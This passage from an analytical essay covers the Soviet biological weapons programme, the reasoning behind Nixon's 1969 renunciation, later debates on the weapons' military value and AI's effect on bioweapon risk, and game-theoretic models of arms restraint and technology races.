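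The Soviet scientists who recommended the new programme expected to receive its funding, and hardly anyone without a stake in it was allowed to know it existed. In Nixon's review, by contrast, diplomats, arms control officials and university scientists could all attack the case for the weapons, and most of them had nothing to gain from keeping the American programme.

### Did Soviet officials think Nixon was lying?

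Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could also argue that the Americans were doing the same work in secret. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told all the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed, in briefings, that the United States still had an offensive programme. Some found the briefings crude. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of the main civilian weapons organisation and defected in 1992, writes in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), that he did not believe Nixon's announcement. He changed his mind only when he toured the former American sites in December 1991 and saw that they were no longer making weapons.

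Soviet officials had a chance to look much earlier, in August 1972, when Boris Petrovsky, the health minister, led a small delegation to former weapons laboratories that the Americans were turning over to cancer research. The conversion had barely started, and Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. It is hard to prove that a country has stopped weapons work, because an empty building may only mean that the work has moved. Soviet officials came to say that the American work had moved to universities and private companies. The Soviet Union was itself putting much of its programme under civilian cover, which may have made this claim easier to believe.

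The scientists' suspicion was probably sincere, but it is less clear that their leaders shared it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen reports that the American programme had closed. He also notes that military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to help the armed forces get money. Some of his evidence for Soviet fears is weak. He thinks Smirnov must have seen a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals described American work on "genetic weapons", but the leadership had made its decision at least five years earlier. A speculative article in an American army journal in 1970 is better evidence, because a Soviet officer would have assumed that the government approved of anything such a journal printed.

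### The American deception

American agencies gave Moscow some reason for suspicion. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the offensive biological programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

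Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and specialist on the Soviet Union, drew attention to the episode and raised the possibility in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had been too clever. The title refers to Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans and passed on the false story.

The deception certainly took place, and it was under way while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case, but it is much less certain that it had any effect. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that it "may have led to" the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true if the false reports influenced how much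 anthrax the Soviet Union prepared to make, but not whether it had a programme.

Leitenberg based his conclusion on interviews with former officials and scientists, and on Central Committee documents that never mention the deception. The documents prove little because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Garthoff's own research gives a better reason to doubt that the deception was decisive. He found a reference in a Russian archive index to a secret decree of 17 August 1967, which reviewed the American chemical and biological programme and called for the Soviet Union to make corresponding preparations. So Soviet leaders wanted to match the Americans more than two years before the renunciation, and disbelief in it cannot explain why. Garthoff could not obtain the decree, and the deception, which began in 1965, may have influenced it too. But the United States did have a large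 programme in 1967, and the Soviet Union did not need false reports to know about it.

The deception probably made Soviet suspicion a little stronger and gave Smirnov another argument, but it is unlikely to have caused the expansion. It was still foolish, because a unilateral renunciation can only influence a rival who believes it.

### What the weapons were for

The United States had described its biological weapons as a deterrent. After 1972 the Soviet Union kept its own weapons secret, so they could not serve that purpose. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff, which planned Soviet military strategy, saw other uses for them. Around 1970 it thought the United States was ahead in nuclear forces and would recover faster from a nuclear war. Biological weapons might reduce that advantage by killing survivors. In a more limited war, they might also disable ports and airfields without destroying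 them.

Many of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named China as the target instead. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and the scientists thought nuclear weapons would not be enough against China's huge population. They were guessing, since none of them had seen the plans.

The Soviet Union may have lacked the means to attack American survivors with biological weapons. Leitenberg says that the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, and that he found no evidence of a long-range missile with a biological warhead. Alibek's memoir describes preparations to arm such missiles, and Alibek was senior enough by the late 1980s to have known about plans of this kind. But preparations don't show that the missiles were ever armed, and Leitenberg could draw on many more witnesses. If Leitenberg is right,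 the weapons mainly threatened Europe and China, and the programme never became able to attack American survivors, which may have been its most important purpose.

Brezhnev may also have had a political motive. He was improving relations with Washington despite critics at home, and a secret weapons programme would have helped to reassure them. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would still "continue massive military programs". This explanation is plausible, but nothing directly connects the remark to biological weapons.

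The scientists' ambition is the best supported of these motives, because many people who knew Ovchinnikov described it independently. The military uses look more like arguments Smirnov could offer to doubtful generals than needs the generals had identified themselves.

### Biopreparat and the size of the programme

A secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The organisation appeared to be a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise but reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which Smirnov headed. A public edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. This gave the civilian scientists the support they had wanted and made Biopreparat look ordinary.

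Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme, and the others belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year if the government expected a major war with the United States.

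FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the Soviet programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history says that the programme employed "as many as 65,000 people" between 1928 and 1992. They may not all have worked there at once, but even a fraction of that number would far exceed the roughly 3,400 people the American programme employed during the Cold War.

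The Soviet program achieved less than Ovchinnikov had promised. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, but according to Leitenberg its stockpile still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. Almost twenty years of extensive research had added no new weapon to it. The Soviet experience is therefore weak evidence against the American judgement that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, though it shows that another nuclear power could still spend heavily on them.

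### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and Yeltsin

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the military institute in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American diplomats challenged Moscow about the outbreak, without success, in telegrams that Mauroni reprints.

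Meselson was among those who found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. He had argued for years that a nuclear power had no good reason to want germ weapons, which may have made him slower to suspect that the Soviet Union had kept them. But he also did much to settle the question. In 1992 he led a team to the city, where they worked out that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound.

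Much stronger evidence of a whole programme came from Pasechnik, an insider who defected in October 1989 and told British and American officials about the work. The two governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and his ministers about it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal documents in which officials debated how to keep up the deception. Gorbachev was losing control of the country by then and relied on hardliners for support, which helps explain why he did not challenge the military over the programme.

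In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. He ordered an end to it, and in September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military laboratories to visits. Alibek defected the same year. But Yeltsin left the officers who had run the programme in their jobs, and Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on visits until they ended in 1996. The Biopreparat sites opened, with the help of Western money for converting them to civilian work, but the three main military laboratories never did. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew the admission and went back to saying that all the Soviet work had been defensive.

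### Who the United States says is cheating now

The American government thinks the programme never ended. In its April compliance report, the State Department (2025) said Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the Convention. It described the Soviet programme as "absorbed, not dismantled".

| Country | Official US finding for 2024 |
|---|---|
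| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is in violation |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is in violation |
| China | Concerns about military research on toxins, and no proof that it destroyed its earlier weapons |
| Iran | Concerns that it could turn legitimate research to weapons if its leaders ordered this |

The report's conclusion about Russia goes further than its public evidence supports. The report cites the costly renovation of a military institute that once worked on viruses as weapons, the continued secrecy of the military sites, and a law against disclosing information about the Soviet programme. All of this would fit an offensive programme, but also a secretive government hiding an old one. Leitenberg said in 2014 that nobody outside could tell whether the laboratories were still doing offensive work. The State Department may have better evidence that is classified,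 and Russia's record of lying about this subject makes the accusation easier to believe. But American officials have overcounted biological weapons programmes before.

In a more recent case, involving a toxin, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, discussed in February 2026 a European finding that Russia had killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a poison found naturally in the skin of a frog. FDD (2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, saw no reason to dispute the finding. FDD treats the killing as a breach of the chemical weapons treaty, but the Biological Weapons Convention also covers toxins, however they are made. A poisoning like this is weak evidence of whether Russia has weapons for use in war.

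In the autumn of 2026, a 28-year-old researcher at a Russian plague institute in Irkutsk died of an infection. Russian officials ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named the cause nearly two weeks later (The Straits Times, *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery*, 2026). The State Department formally asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). Nothing published so far connects the death to weapons. These institutes are so closed that outsiders find it hard to tell an ordinary laboratory accident from something worse.

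### Why the United States did not rebuild its weapons

From at least 1980, American officials suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty on biological weapons, and President Reagan's administration formally accused it of doing so in a report to Congress in January 1984. Reagan also persuaded Congress to restart production of chemical weapons. He did not try to restart production of biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union was accused of breaking the treaty on those and no treaty yet banned making chemical ones.

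The treaty was one reason. The United States could have withdrawn from it at three months' notice, but would then have taken much of the blame for destroying a ban it accused Moscow of breaking. The evidence was also disputed until Pasechnik defected, and Yeltsin confirmed it only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Soviet cheating also didn't weaken the original military argument for renouncing biological weapons, which rested on the American nuclear arsenal and not on the size of the Soviet biological stockpile. The case for chemical weapons rested on their use in battle, so Reagan could consistently rebuild the chemical arsenal without rebuilding the biological one.

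A country that renounces a weapon because it has little use for it can therefore stand by that decision even if a rival cheats. If Nixon had given up germ weapons only on the understanding that the Soviet Union would too, the discovery of the Soviet programme would have removed his reason. But such a renunciation gives the rival little reason to follow. The Soviet Union lost nothing by cheating until others found out, and it gained the chance to surprise countries that had stopped preparing for germ warfare. Zilinskas thinks that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for an attack with the weapons the Soviet Union developed. Rebuilding the American stockpile would not have protected any of them from the resulting disease.

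## How advances in biology have tested the judgement since 1975

Nixon's advisers assessed biological weapons in 1969, before anyone could splice genes from one organism into another. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, but the military judgement behind it could become obsolete, and some of the scientists who wanted the treaty expected this to happen.

### Lederberg's warning

Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist and Nobel laureate who advised the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, agreed with Nixon's advisers about the biological weapons of the day. In *The Control of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Lederberg (1972) wrote that they offered "precarious if any advantages" over conventional weapons in planned operations, and that their main use might be against crops or in surprise attacks on cities. He also wrote that nobody had realistically tested them in the field.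 This is hard to reconcile with the Pacific trials, unless he had not heard of them or meant tests on people.

Lederberg worried more that molecular biology might later produce weapons that were still unreliable but cheap, and able to spread disease "throughout the species". An army would have little use for such a weapon, but he thought it might tempt "a militant movement lacking in other resources". So he expected biology to make germs more dangerous without necessarily making them better military weapons, and a study of military utility could miss that change.

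This gave Lederberg a reason to want a treaty early. In his account, Western governments accepted the risk of hidden cheating to prevent a technology race that would develop and spread the weapons. Kissinger had told Nixon almost the opposite, that weak checks were adequate because the weapons had questionable utility. If biology makes the weapons more useful, Kissinger's argument gets weaker and Lederberg's gets stronger. The negotiators made some allowance for this in Article XII, which provided for a conference after five years to consider new science.

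### Defensive research and the claims of the 1980s

Nixon's protection against a change in the science was defensive research, which Kissinger had presented as a guard against technological surprise. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, reported that a new vaccine typically took eight to ten years to develop, and a new weapon two to three. So the government could learn about a new agent through research but would probably not be able to protect many people in time.

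Defensive research can also look like preparation for an attack. In 1970 the government promised to do this work as openly as possible, but thought it might have to classify threat assessments and studies of the country's vulnerability. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret Defense Department and CIA projects, including a small production plant and tests of Soviet-designed bomblets. The agencies called the work defensive and legal. According to Koblentz, it still raised doubts at home and abroad about the American commitment to the treaty.

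The Reagan administration was the first to reject the 1969 judgement openly. In the summer of 1986, Douglas Feith, a Defense Department official, told a House subcommittee that the old view of germ weapons as militarily insignificant was "quite unsustainable". He argued that the methods behind designer drugs also made designer germs possible. If he was right, the assumption that had made the Biological Weapons Convention seem safe without inspectors no longer held. Shulman (1986), in *Military Spending Spurs Interest In Research on Biological Weapons*, reported that the department expected to spend $73.2 million on research in 1987, most of it on vaccines, up from $14.9 million when Reagan took office.

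Richard Novick, a molecular biologist in New York, argued that genetic engineering would do little to make germs controllable in the foreseeable future. The Soviet programme was the best test of this disagreement, although neither man could have known its results in 1986. The Soviet Union had indeed come to see the weapons as worth a huge investment. But its stockpile still held no genetically modified strains in 1990, so Feith's claim about what the new biology could already do was at least premature.

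### Deterring, coercing and winning battles

After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, political scientists took up the question. Susan Martin argued in 2002 that biological weapons were badly suited to the battlefield but would let even small states deter great powers. She expected their spread to change world politics as much as nuclear weapons had. She thought the uncertainty of their effects mattered little, because even a small chance of a successful retaliatory strike should deter an attack on a country's vital interests.

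Gregory Koblentz, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed with her on both points. He argued that strategic deterrence requires a country to be confident that it can do unacceptable damage after a surprise attack. An attacker can choose when to use biological weapons, but a retaliating country may not be able to. Its enemy can also vaccinate people and hand out masks.

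Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a threat deters only an enemy who knows about it, and that knowledge lets the enemy prepare. Koblentz gives two examples. In 1991 Iraq hid a reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads and authorised their commanders to fire if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad. Neither Israel nor the United States knew of this policy until Iraqi officials revealed it in 1995. North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because its leaders thought their new weapons would restrain the United States, which did not know about them.

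The 2003 Iraq war is stronger evidence against Martin's argument. The American government believed Iraq still had biological weapons, began vaccinating soldiers against smallpox, and invaded. The suspected arsenal helped to provoke the attack. Martin could answer that American officials doubted Iraq could retaliate, but opponents will often have the same doubt about a weak state with biological weapons.

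Coercion fails for a similar reason. Koblentz cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who argued that a strategy that depends on surprise cannot be used to coerce, because making the threat would give the surprise away.

Koblentz rated the weapons more highly in war itself. He accepted that, at the front, their delayed effects and the weather limited them to static battles of attrition. He thought they would be most useful further back, against supply networks, reinforcements and headquarters, where a commander can plan around the delay. He called the belief that they lacked military utility a "myth" that grew out of the 1969 decision. He wrote that the weapons may have had only marginal value for the United States, but a dissatisfied state planning a war of conquest might value surprise and the chance to capture cities undamaged.

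Koblentz's argument differs less from the 1969 judgement than it first appears. The interagency report had also listed attacks on rear areas as a possible use, and Meselson had always said that weaker states might want biological weapons even though the United States did not need them. Koblentz's evidence that other governments valued the weapons is mixed. The Soviet programme is strong evidence. He also cites an official count of states suspected of developing the weapons, which rose from four in 1972 to thirteen, but Poor Toulabi's later research found only about four active programmes at the time Koblentz was writing.

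### What recent assessments say about armies

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, argue in detail that the old judgement still holds. They count about two dozen state programmes since 1900, with no more than ten running at once. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed effective weapons, and Japan's attacks on China were the only large-scale use. Scientists often persuaded governments to start programmes with only vague ideas about how an army would use the results, much as Ovchinnikov did in Moscow.

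Cross and Carus see little reason to expect recent science to start an arms race, since governments do not adopt a weapon merely because it has become possible. They think toxins remain useful for assassination, and germs perhaps for sabotage or attacks on crops and livestock. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence*, from the US National Defense University, adds that covert use might appeal to a state because doubt about who caused an outbreak makes it harder for the victim to respond.

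They infer from the near absence of biological warfare that governments saw little use in the weapons, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 either, and few people conclude that nuclear weapons are useless. They also accept that intelligence agencies can rarely detect a small covert programme, so the low number of known programmes may partly reflect successful concealment. The small size of the known programmes is better evidence, since governments that valued the weapons highly would probably have spent more on them.

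Official opinion in the United States is close to theirs on the use of biological weapons by armies. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, noted after a workshop that almost nobody had used biological agents for military or terrorist purposes, and found that specialists had a clearer sense of "risk and danger than of extant threat". The Army treats germs as something to defend against. Defense One (2026) reports that its new biodefence strategy acknowledges shortfalls that COVID-19 exposed. The Army is also interested in field kits that could identify a sample as a known or new threat in about a day.

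### Small groups and AI tools

Most of the alarm about artificial intelligence and biological weapons concerns people outside any army. Chatbots can answer questions and help with laboratory problems, and specialised programs can design proteins or genetic sequences. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, such tools could reduce the expertise, time and cost needed to make biological weapons, but will probably also bring large benefits for medicine.

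Terrorists have seldom come close to an effective biological weapon so far. According to an assessment published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, terrorists in the years after 2001 experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality, but AI and synthetic biology will probably let them do much more. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive but lacked the competence, which AI might supply. Koblentz writes that the cult released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and that nobody noticed until its leaders' trial years later, because it had mistakenly used harmless versions.

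Evidence that AI can supply expertise has grown quickly. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory work. The AI company Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4 model was significantly better than a web search at advising novices on producing biological weapons, and applied its strictest safeguards to the model. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them.

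Assessments in this field go out of date quickly. According to Nabi, the US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that AI systems still could not design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. In 2026, Guerra wrote in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses. A new virus may be harmless to people, so this does not show that AI can design one capable of causing a pandemic. But after only eighteen months, the Academies' conclusion is a poor guide to the future.

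Anthropic also published a report in September 2026 on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) notes that the company blocked this work voluntarily and that no law guards against such misuse. The cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon. Because the users were scientists, the cases also provide little evidence of how far AI can help a novice.

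Some specialists remain doubtful. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, accepts that AI could contribute to biological weapons but calls the possibility "distant". Cross and Carus describe AI's effect on less skilled users as "untested and unproven", and quote a Cambridge researcher who thinks that anyone making a weapon would still need repeated real-world tests. They also rely on the argument that specialists learn much of what they know by working together. This argument was strong against the fear that terrorists would simply follow a written recipe, but it is weaker against a system that can help a user work out why an experiment failed, since that is part of what an experienced colleague provides.

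A small group also needs predictable results less than an army does, so a low rating of the weapons' military utility is little reassurance about terrorism. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, based at the Atlantic Council, concluded after a meeting in June 2026 that AI fundamentally transforms the biological threat. The commission wants the government to invest in AI for defence too, including for disease surveillance and tracing the source of an attack.

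### Which of the 1969 reasons have lasted

The advisers' reasons have aged differently because only some of them were about biology.

| Reason given in 1969 | Does it depend on technology? | How it stands now |
|---|---|---|
| The effects are unreliable | Largely | Open to challenge, though nobody can ethically test lethal effects on people |
| Disease might spread out of control | Largely | Still serious, and COVID-19 made it more vivid |
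| Victims fall ill too late | Very little | Mostly unchanged, since infection takes time |
| Nuclear weapons already do the job | No | Unchanged for nuclear powers, but no help against an unidentified attacker |
| Germ weapons would help weaker opponents | The aim does not, but the means do | A stronger reason for restraint, which may achieve less |

Advances in biology could most easily overturn Nixon's public reasons for renouncing biological weapons, which were their unpredictability and the risk of epidemics. The argument Kissinger put first in private, that the US had a nuclear deterrent, has held up better because even a perfectly reliable biological weapon would add little to that deterrent.

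Meselson's argument about weaker states has become more important, because a strong country now has even more reason to want nobody to have these weapons. It has also become harder to act on. If AI lets weak states and small groups develop for themselves what Meselson expected them to copy from the United States, American restraint keeps less from them. An essay collection from NTI, which works on reducing nuclear and biological threats, focuses on changing what states want, on the grounds that controls on materials and knowledge are likely to struggle against well-funded states.

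### Whether a norm has replaced the judgement

If the technical reasons for restraint are weakening, moral revulsion might now do more to hold governments back. Nabi accepts the scholar Michelle Bentley's argument that a taboo has kept states from using the biological weapons they possessed, but he thinks the argument doesn't hold for small groups that reject the taboo.

Cross and Carus assign the norm a smaller role, even among states. They argue that governments readily renounce weapons they consider useless, especially if doing so earns diplomatic credit. They add that the norm has come under increasing challenge without any visible rise in the number of programmes. NTI's published history is consistent with this. Of the 44 countries it considers, 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, and most of those had abandoned it by the time they joined the Convention. Yet Cross and Carus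 also observe that states go to great lengths to hide these programmes, partly because they fear condemnation.

The two explanations are hard to separate because each affects the other. Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the chemical weapons taboo, argued that moral disapproval shapes judgements of a weapon's usefulness. Officers who find a weapon disgraceful may never work out how to fight with it, and then report that it has no military value. The American armed services' reluctance to adopt germ weapons could have begun partly this way.

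The most informative cases are those where the norm against the weapons conflicts with the judgement of their utility. Soviet leaders came to think the weapons worth having, and the treaty they had signed did not stop them. The Reagan administration is a more encouraging example. It did not rebuild the weapons even though Feith had called them militarily significant, but it also had its nuclear arsenal to rely on.

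Koblentz suggests that the Geneva Protocol and the Convention may have partly inspired the Japanese and Soviet programmes that followed them. An aggressor could reasonably conclude from a treaty banning a weapon that other countries feared it and would be unprepared for it.

Lederberg was impatient with moral distinctions between ways of killing people, but he expected the treaty's moral standard to become more valuable the longer countries respected it. That standard also depends on what governments do in their own laboratories. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* treats this as the main challenge for American biodefence, because defensive work that looks offensive could weaken the norm against deliberately causing disease. The danger is greater now than in 1970, when officials in Washington could still reassure themselves that nobody had much to gain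 from the weapons.

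## When a finding of small advantage leads states to restraint

Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, but neither superpower would have given up its nuclear missiles unilaterally. A small model with invented figures can explain the difference, and it also shows how easily a case for restraint can fail.

### Keeping or giving up a weapon

Let A be the advantage a weapon adds to what a state already has, C the cost of keeping it, and S the harm the state suffers because its example encourages others to acquire the weapon. The net value of keeping the weapon is A − C − S.

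Suppose A is 1, C is 0.5 and S is 1. Keeping the weapon is worth −0.5, so the state should give it up. A rival's weapon may do the state great harm, but the state suffers that harm whether or not it has the weapon too. Giving up its own weapon is therefore better by 0.5 whatever the rival does.

The harm from encouraging others, S, determines the result here. If S were zero, the weapon would be worth keeping, with a value of 0.5, which is roughly how the Joint Chiefs saw germ weapons in 1969.

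If A rises to 5 and the costs stay the same, keeping the weapon is worth 3.5. Suppose also that each state loses 6 if its rival has the weapon. The table shows what one state receives for each combination of choices.

| | Rival gives up | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak weapon (A = 1), state keeps | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| Weak weapon, state gives up | 0 | −6 |
| Strong weapon (A = 5), state keeps | 3.5 | −2.5 |
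| Strong weapon, state gives up | 0 | −6 |

If the weapon is strong, both states would rather both give it up, for a payoff of 0 each, than both keep it, for −2.5. But each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the states can escape it only through an agreement that each can check. If the weapon is weak, they need no such agreement, because neither is tempted to keep it.

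A state that gives up a weak weapon still has a good reason to want a treaty, since a rival's weapon would leave it worse off by 6. The rival may value the weapon more highly, as Soviet leaders came to do, and keep it. The state then ends up at −6, but it would have ended up at −6.5 if it had kept its own weapon.

### Uncertainty and the option to rebuild

The case for giving up the weak weapon is fragile if its value might rise, which is the point of the argument about technological surprise. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a discovery raises A from 1 to 20. The expected advantage becomes 2.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), and keeping the weapon is worth 1.4. Any chance above about 2.6 per cent would justify keeping it.

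However, a state can keep part of this option without a stockpile. Suppose it continues research at a cost of 0.2 and rebuilds only if the discovery comes. If it could rebuild at once, this policy would be worth 1.65, more than the stockpile, because the state avoids a loss of 0.5 in the nine cases out of ten where nothing changes. If the delay halved the new advantage, the policy would be worth only 0.65. With these figures, the stockpile is better if the delay would remove more than an eighth of the advantage, so Wheeler's warning about the time needed to reopen a closed plant was a serious objection.

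But the calculation overstates the stockpile's value by assuming that the weapon a state holds today is the one that will become useful. A discovery in biology would more likely lead to a new agent, and old stocks would help little in making it. Most of the option's value would then lie in knowledge and trained people, which a research programme can preserve.

Defensive research can show a government that A has changed, but it preserves only some of the ability to build a weapon because it may not include engineering and production. A production plant on standby would preserve more of that ability, but other countries might take it as a sign that the owner still wanted the weapon, which would bring back some of the harm S.

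### Why verified agreements are rare

Most research on arms control is about weapons that states want. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states that bargain repeatedly. The first may secretly invest in arms, and the second may respond by arming or going to war. The first may also accept monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may help its rival in a war. They assume that the first state would arm without a deal and set aside the case where it would not as "uninteresting", although Nixon's advisers thought they were in that situation.

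They find that a deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

For example, suppose both states have agreed to give up the strong weapon in the table, and that a state caught cheating then faces a rearmed rival. Cheating brings 3.5 if undetected and −2.5 if detected, so deterring it requires at least a 58 per cent chance of detection. The agreement saves each side 2.5 compared with both keeping the weapon. If inspections good enough to reach 58 per cent exposed secrets worth more than 2.5, the inspected state would refuse them and both would stay armed.

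Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. Their evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had ended its programmes, because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but not armies or air forces. These cases fit the theory well, but three cases cannot show that the same trade-off explains most failures elsewhere.

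The theory also implies that the faster a state can arm, the more closely others have to watch it. Iraq worried the United States partly because it had kept the people who could restart its programmes. But being able to rebuild quickly also makes a threat to respond to cheating more believable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in developing advanced AI and finds that it can last only while each country has time to answer a secret advance. In the main example, the pause can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. The figures depend on assumed values, but the reasoning applies to any weapon that a cheating state could build quickly, though it matters much less when neither side wants the weapon.

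In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies are hardest to monitor. They rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they will learn more about other things. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and place five technologies there: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953.

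The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone. They count it as support for their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. Their theory does not explain why governments signed it anyway, but the payoff model does, if those governments thought they were giving up very little. Vaynman and Volpe are right that military advantage cannot explain every outcome, since two states often fail to limit weapons that both would be better off without. But a small advantage can make an agreement possible where their theory would predict none.

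Arms control can restrain more than weapons of small advantage. The superpowers limited long-range missiles in the 1970s, when each side could count the other's by satellite, although both certainly thought those missiles were critical. Some sceptics still doubt that such limits are possible. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals", and the prisoner's dilemma does give governments a reason to resist.

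### When better information makes a race more dangerous

A finding that a weapon has little value is information, and some models of technology races suggest that information can do harm. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus its safety level always wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster is. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" (how much it minds another team winning) if it loses to a safe winner.

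For two fully hostile teams with capabilities drawn from 0 to 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 |
| Their own capability only | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little reason to take risks with safety, because it may already be ahead. When both capabilities are known and the teams are close, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

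Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, include luck in their model of a race because it is unrealistic to assume that the leader always wins. They show that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is very likely to decide the outcome. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. They illustrate the harm secrecy can do with Soviet boasting in the 1950s, which convinced American officials that the United States was far behind in long-range missiles. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

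Neither model shows that publishing a finding of small advantage is dangerous, because in both the information is about each side's ability to build the technology, and everyone already knows what winning is worth. The closest thing to such a finding is lower enmity, since a state should mind less if its rival wins something of little use. In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, halving enmity cuts the 42 per cent risk to 23 per cent.

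Publishing an assessment of a weapon's value may also reveal how well the weapon works and how far its owner has developed it. The results of the Pacific trials, for example, would have shown other governments what germ weapons could do to a city. A government that wants to persuade others that a weapon offers little advantage may have good reason to withhold some of the evidence, which makes its conclusion harder to believe.

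Two recent models deal more directly with the value of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligent AI or pause, with racing assumed to carry a 15 per cent risk of disaster. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with a fairly predictable outcome, their formula favours pausing, even if the rival races, once the harm from a disaster reaches about 8.9 times the value of a safe win. That threshold drops to about 5.9 if the winner's advantage falls by 30 per cent, or to about 2.2 if their measure of technological uncertainty doubles instead.

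Uncertainty favours restraint in their model because a state that doubts cutting corners will win the race has less reason to take the risk. In the example of the 10 per cent chance, uncertainty favoured keeping the weapon because it might turn out to be far more valuable than it looked.

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a standoff in which each side decides how long to hold out before conceding, while the risk of disaster grows. When the two sides start out alike, better private knowledge of what each stands to gain makes a peaceful end more likely, and higher stakes make it less likely. When they start out unequal, better information for only one side can make peace less likely. Private knowledge of this kind is closer to what Nixon's advisers provided, an estimate of what the weapons were worth to their own country. This is only an analogy,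 because giving up a weapon differs from conceding in a crisis.

### Conditions for restraint

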